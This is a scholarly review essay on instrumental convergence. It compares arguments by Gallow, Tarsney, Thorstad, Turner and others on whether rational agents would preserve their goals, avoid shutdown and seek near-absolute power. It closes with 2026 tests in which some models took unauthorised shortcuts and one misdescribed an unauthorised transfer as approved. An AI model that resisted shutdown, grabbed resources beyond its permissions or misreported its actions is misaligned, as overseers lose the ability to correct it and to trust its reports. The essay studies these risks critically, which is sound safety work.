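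The same reasoning produces the bias towards having more choices. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia likes it more than every later one. If there are n prizes and their utilities are independent and identically distributed, Sia waits on the first day with probability (n − 1)/n, or 90% if there are ten. Gallow gives no exact figure, but he puts the chance that the first prize is the best far below 50%.

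Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices, so Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best act available now in light of that prediction. A resolute Sia is likely to wait because n − 1 of the n plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the others. Both are equally likely to wait in this case, but Gallow warns that the size of the bias can differ in other cases.

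Gallow's Russian roulette example separates wanting more choices from wanting to survive. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow considers a resolute Sia that is equally likely to adopt any plan. If we invent a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. Averaged over the eleven plans, Sia's chance of dying is about 53%. Gallow says a sophisticated Sia is less likely to play than a resolute one, but still more likely to play than to take the safe option.

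The example works because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. An agent that survives in the real world can usually go on making choices, which is why Tarsney could treat survival as a form of power. So the roulette case shows that an agent can survive without having power, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

### The timing problem

Keeping one's desires is thus the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires even this. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* they distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, which concerns the goals an agent actually has. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, means-rationality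 no longer requires it to take the means to that goal. So, they argue, an agent that drops a goal is at no time failing to take a required means to a goal it has.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unpainted. The critic holds that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection and answer that means-rationality allows you to set yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in neglecting the necessary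 means, no matter when the resulting failure happens.

The critic is right about an agent like Sia, whose present desires rank whole histories, including the parts that come after a change of desires. A change that leads to a worse history therefore has lower expected utility now. Other commenters make a similar point by contrasting an agent that judges every future day by its present values with one that judges each day by the values it will have on that day. Only the first kind of agent has a reason to protect its values. Southan grants that AI systems may well be of this kind, but he regards this as an additional assumption, which is not justified in a thesis about all rational agents. He also says that preserving a goal is usually rational, and that the paper does not predict what agents will do. Its conclusion is therefore compatible with Gallow's, which is about what Sia is likely to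 do if it maximises expected utility by its present desires.

### How the two models compare

Gallow complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, and this complaint might seem to apply to Tarsney's results on inclusion and interiority. Tarsney quotes it and admits that these results are elementary. He replies that they also show when agents will take risks for power, and that they support the more specific claims about survival, information and resources. He adds that the definition Gallow had in mind depends on an agent's particular ends, while Tarsney's do not.

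This answers the charge of triviality, since accepting power without risking anything differs from taking a gamble to get it. Gallow separately worries about defining power as having more options, because more options take more effort to think through and may make others resentful. Tarsney's agents deliberate without effort. He can count other people's hostility as part of the outcomes, but then the option sets may no longer be nested as inclusion requires.

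In Gallow's model, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two single lotteries, whereas Tarsney's conditions allow one to be much more popular, because they permit distributions on which nearly every agent likes two outcomes out of three. Gallow's assumptions also give an answer for the pair of branches that Tarsney used to show that no complete ranking of power is possible. In that pair, removing an outcome is better than boosting one whenever the middle utility m exceeds 1/3. Reflecting the utilities about their average turns m into 1 − m, so m is as likely to be below 1/3 as above 2/3. Sia is therefore at least as likely to choose removal as boosting, and does so about 68% of the time if the utilities follow the same normal distribution. Gallow gets this answer by excluding distributions on which most agents are hard to please, and ignorance of an agent's goals does not obviously justify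 that.

A further difference, which neither paper spells out, is that an outcome in a grand-world decision specifies the act that led to it. No outcome can follow from two different acts, so the option set after one act can never include the option set after another. Inclusion and interiority, the relations behind Tarsney's most striking results, therefore never apply. Permuted interiority also fails, because after any act the agent cannot give any probability to outcomes that specify a different act, so its option set has no interior.

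Permuted inclusion can still apply, because it allows relabelling. In the prize game, the option set after waiting contains a relabelled copy of the option set after taking the first prize. Tarsney's theorem then guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to wait as to take the prize. But in this game his symmetry condition gives the same probability of waiting as before, (n − 1)/n, without assuming independence, if ties have probability zero.

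Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. He accepts that no goal could then be absolutely convergent, since an agent might be arbitrarily averse to any particular act. But he suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Gallow's example of changing desires fits this suggestion, since letting Sia care about the change reduces its chance of keeping its desires from 75% to 67%, which is still well above half.

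Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe these results. Tarsney sees an element of truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, while Gallow calls it mostly false because, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. This standard is demanding, since Bostrom claimed only that his list holds in a wide range of situations. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he cannot say how common the exceptions are.

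### Objections to Gallow's draft

Gallow (2023) first posted the paper as a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, and readers on LessWrong raised objections that also apply to the published version. One reader complained that none of his cases contains an act like improving technology or gathering resources. The reader proposed a model in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent acts a million times. An ordinary act changes one number by 0.01, but an agent that first improves its technology can then change numbers by 0.1. The reader thought it clear that most agents with random desires would improve their technology first.

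Gallow replied that he had set out to prove results about every decision, and that he did not know what would happen in this one. More plans might begin with the technology, which would favour it, but those plans might also leave more to chance. He was sure only that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. The reader answered that this is the wrong comparison, because any two plans can have equal odds even though nearly all the plans that turn out best begin with improving technology. The reader is right, and Gallow's own argument about waiting relies on the same point. The point also weakens his reply to another reader, who had asked whether any goal except suicide fails to make survival useful, because he answered partly by comparing one plan for survival with one other plan.

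Several readers objected to the assumption that utilities are independent, arguing that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. For example, suppose outcomes differ only in the agent's choice of act and its final position on a line. Without technology it can finish at −1, 0 or 1, and with technology at −10, 0 or 10. If all six utilities are independent and identically distributed, each choice is equally likely to contain the best world, so the agent's greater reach gives it no advantage. If utility instead rises or falls steadily along the line, and the agent does not care about the act itself, every such agent chooses the technology. Independence also means that two worlds which differ only in the button Sia pressed are as unrelated in value as any other two, but an agent whose goals concern the outside world is unlikely to value them that way.

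Tarsney does not assume independence, but his symmetry condition treats every pair of outcomes in the same way, so a random agent cannot tend to value neighbouring outcomes more alike than other pairs. His results on inclusion and interiority do not need symmetry, so this problem affects only the relations that allow relabelling.

When a reader doubted that his models correspond to reality, Gallow replied that his account of rationality was standard expected utility theory and that the natural place to object was his distribution over desires. He said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the thesis, and asked critics which one they would use instead. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary choice is the distribution that actual training methods produce, which nobody can work out from the idea of a random goal.

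## From seeking power to disempowering humanity

A forecast that real agents will pursue power leaves open how much they will pursue, whatever their goals turn out to be. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the amount. He takes that case from Carlsmith, who argues that (1) by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents, which have the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

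Thorstad thinks this argument needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He uses bank robbery to illustrate how far this goes beyond ordinary power-seeking. Nearly everyone pursues some money, such as a monthly salary, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and very few seek control of the world. Most would not want such control even if they thought they could get it.

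The comparison with people does not show how common such restraint would be among artificial agents, because people's scruples come from particular desires that an agent with unknown goals may lack.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and in many models this means avoiding shutdown. In a 2026 paper, Thorstad makes three objections to using these theorems as evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

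He calls one of them premise shifting. He thinks the theorems most naturally support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being shut down. That claim is a reply to people who propose switching off a dangerous agent, but it assumes that the agent is already dangerous. Thorstad also considers how the theorems might support Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Perhaps an agent must take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might itself close options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent might also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The fact that agents seek POWER in the technical sense does not help the argument either, because an agent that wants to benefit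 humanity or save the whales could also want to be in a good position to achieve its goals.

Thorstad is right about what the theorems leave unproved, but avoiding shutdown may matter more than he allows. The theorems also cover agents whose goals would not disempower humanity. If an agent with slightly wrong goals resists shutdown, people lose a simple way to correct it, and the agent has a reason to weaken anyone who could switch it off. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but Turner and colleagues do not show that they would.

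Another objection is that designers may be able to remove the threat easily, in which case it is not durable. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, so the theorems imply that entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as going anywhere else.

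In the earlier example of six deals, a patient agent avoided shutdown two thirds of the time. To use numbers that are not Thorstad's, suppose eight dream states replace shutdown, while states A and B remain. The agent can stay in any of these ten states, and each has a different reward. The best state is then a dream in 80% of deals. But if the agent values all eight dreams equally, they count as one state again, and it avoids Dreamland in two thirds of deals.

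Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues agree that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can remove the threat by telling agents about it. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive. They could perhaps accept the first answer, because Dreamland must offer as many distinct possibilities as the rest of the agent's world, and it is not obvious how to arrange that outside a model. The second answer is more damaging because it makes the result depend on which possibilities the modeller chooses to list separately.

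Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its values. In one of his examples, an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of these values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values, and Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is implausible that he could easily have had these the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of rearrangements in which a crime has the highest value from one half to three quarters, but it hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

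Turner now makes a related point himself in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), arguing that instrumental convergence always requires assumptions about which goals AI systems will have and how they turn goals into plans. He is answering people who argue that the danger lies in the plans themselves because most plans for achieving something extremely hard would also kill everyone. Turner replies that a system might choose a safer plan with a lower chance of success. The world determines how much lower that chance would be, but whether the system accepts it depends on how the system chooses between plans. He does not conclude from this that advanced AI is safe.

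A commenter on Turner's essay objected that a count can still be a good first explanation. Very few arrangements of gas particles put nearly all of them in one of two connected containers. This explains why closing the opening between the containers will not trap nearly all the particles in one of them, even though some device could in principle do it. The commenter left open whether AI is like this. The gas count works because the particles mix so thoroughly that no arrangement is favoured, whereas designers use training to favour some goals over others.

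Thorstad's 2024 version contained three further objections. The "wise fool problem" is that theorists assume agents wise enough to defeat humanity but model them with forms of reinforcement learning too simple to describe even human thought. This objection has less force against Tarsney, who does not use reinforcement learning. "Designer neutrality" means that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. "Amorality" is the objection that many theorems are about agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

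### Whether training could produce catastrophic goals

Many writers defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without theorems, arguing that people will deploy misaligned agents and that these agents will want catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. A dangerous agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achieving it could outweigh that harm.

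Training can go wrong in at least two ways that might produce such an agent. In reward misspecification, designers reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works during training but fails elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments.

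Thorstad answers that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the scale of misalignment the argument needs. A system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to misunderstand its instructions so badly. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider giving all living people tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

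These answers are good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence of how an agent would behave. A system can describe the right action and then take a different one, and Thorstad notes that an agent with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. His reply is more convincing about the scale of the harm. The tomato and key examples show that training can produce unintended goals, but not that a system that understands the consequences well would pursue such goals at humanity's expense.

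### Absolute power

Tarsney partly answers the question of degree. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With three outcomes, the option set of an agent with absolute power is the whole triangle of lotteries. It includes every other option set, so no expected-utility maximiser can do better in any other position. If an agent currently cannot rule out any outcome completely, absolute power is superior by interiority too, and every agent with non-uniform utilities strictly prefers it. Absolute power is very unlikely in practice, but a small change in an option set changes its value only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

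Tarsney's theorem that no measure of power can rank every pair of options therefore matters less for agents with a good chance of such power. He expects most expected-utility maximisers to be tempted by it unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

The following calculation, which is not Tarsney's, shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose an agent's expected utility is 0.95 if it gains near-absolute power and 0 if it tries and fails. If it can expect 0.5 without seeking power, it should try only if its chance of success exceeds about 53%. If it can expect 0.9 without seeking power, that chance must exceed about 95%. But if failure still leaves it with 0.4, and it can expect 0.5 without trying, a chance of about 18% is enough.

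The prediction is much weaker in a world with many comparable powers. Even the most powerful people today cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing power usually brings great risks and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. With the same utilities and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attempt would be worthwhile only if failure left the agent almost no worse off than not trying.

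Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, for instance, an agent that has seized power can no longer reach an outcome in which it never seized power.

Thorstad's 2026 paper does not respond to Tarsney's results. The only work of Tarsney's it cites is on deception, although Tarsney thanks Thorstad for comments on the paper about power. Two of the three objections would have little force against the results on inclusion, interiority and absolute power, because these do not depend on permuting an agent's values. Dreamland also could not compete with absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could choose to dream. The same two objections do threaten Tarsney's relations that allow relabelled outcomes. Premise shifting applies to everything Tarsney proves, but he would have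 little reason to dispute it, because he sets out to defend only one premise of the argument for catastrophe.

### Whether one agent's power costs others theirs

An agent could gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from other people. He imagines a group ordering pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

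Tarsney suggests that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to disempower others. For example, if two people insist on different toppings for the same pizza, they cannot both have the power to guarantee their own choice. He leaves it to future research to work out when this happens. Until someone does, his theorems do not show that random agents would tend to disempower humanity.

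Some agents might be averse to seeking power. Tarsney replies that such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, but this holds only as long as we know nothing about an agent's preferences. If developers train a system to respect human authority, we have some reason to expect an aversion, though how strong that reason is depends on how well the training works.

Tarsney thinks precise probabilities are somewhat irrelevant when the risk is catastrophic. He says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. He is more interested in how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it much worse off. He is right that even odds would be alarming if they described a real agent. But the odds for a random agent apply to a real one only if the real agent's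 goals are close to random, and Tarsney doesn't argue that they will be.

Tarsney explicitly declines to defend the orthogonality thesis or the claim that alignment will be very difficult. Future agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or values so close to human ones that their power would be benign. The argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that a power-seeking superhuman agent would be catastrophic. Tarsney mentions three possible reasons why it would be: humanity's loss of power might be a catastrophe in itself, the agent might use its power for terrible final goals, or it might kill or enslave people to protect its position.

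### How strong the thesis needs to be

Defenders of the argument can also reply that they do not need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This reply appears in an exchange about *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that describes four main ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, AI systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper gives instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that the systems' goals would protect us.

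Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the thesis leaves open how much power agents will seek and how they will weigh it against other things they value. A father needs some power to care for his children, but that does not mean more power is always in his interest. Svarc thinks Cappelen and his co-authors need a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an agent's best chance of getting what it wants all things considered, even if this causes destruction to humanity.

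Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with the point about degree but deny that they need the stronger claim. They never said that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed, so convergence need only lower its chances by a few percentage points. They also suggest that the way people treat AI systems could strengthen the argument, because a desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace these systems, expropriate their labour and frustrate most of their goals. The estimate then multiplies three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows given both. With invented values of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 3%.

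This is a good answer to the demand for a near-universal claim, since even a 3% chance of catastrophe would be serious. But Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate the three probabilities, and the last one depends on how far an agent would go to gain power, which is the question Svarc and Thorstad ask.

Svarc also points out that nation states have conflicting goals but have not destroyed humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are similarly powerful, whereas people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Tarsney's prediction likewise becomes stronger as the balance of power disappears.

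### Tests of current models

Tests published in 2026 show that frontier models sometimes take access or resources without authorisation, though not often. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux system and estimated that they sought power in between 0% and about 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits. Each task had eight versions, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for none. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs of the basic version, which forbade it, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. They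 also took a permitted shortcut less often when it did not help with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful. In one run, a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance team, so a model's account of its own actions can be unreliable. Tarsney's theorems are about goals drawn at random, while these tests concern the goals that models have after training and instruction, so the low rates do not refute the theorems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour they found does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis either. The tests give some evidence of how far real agents differ from random ones, but only when the stakes are small, since none of the tasks offered anything close to absolute power.
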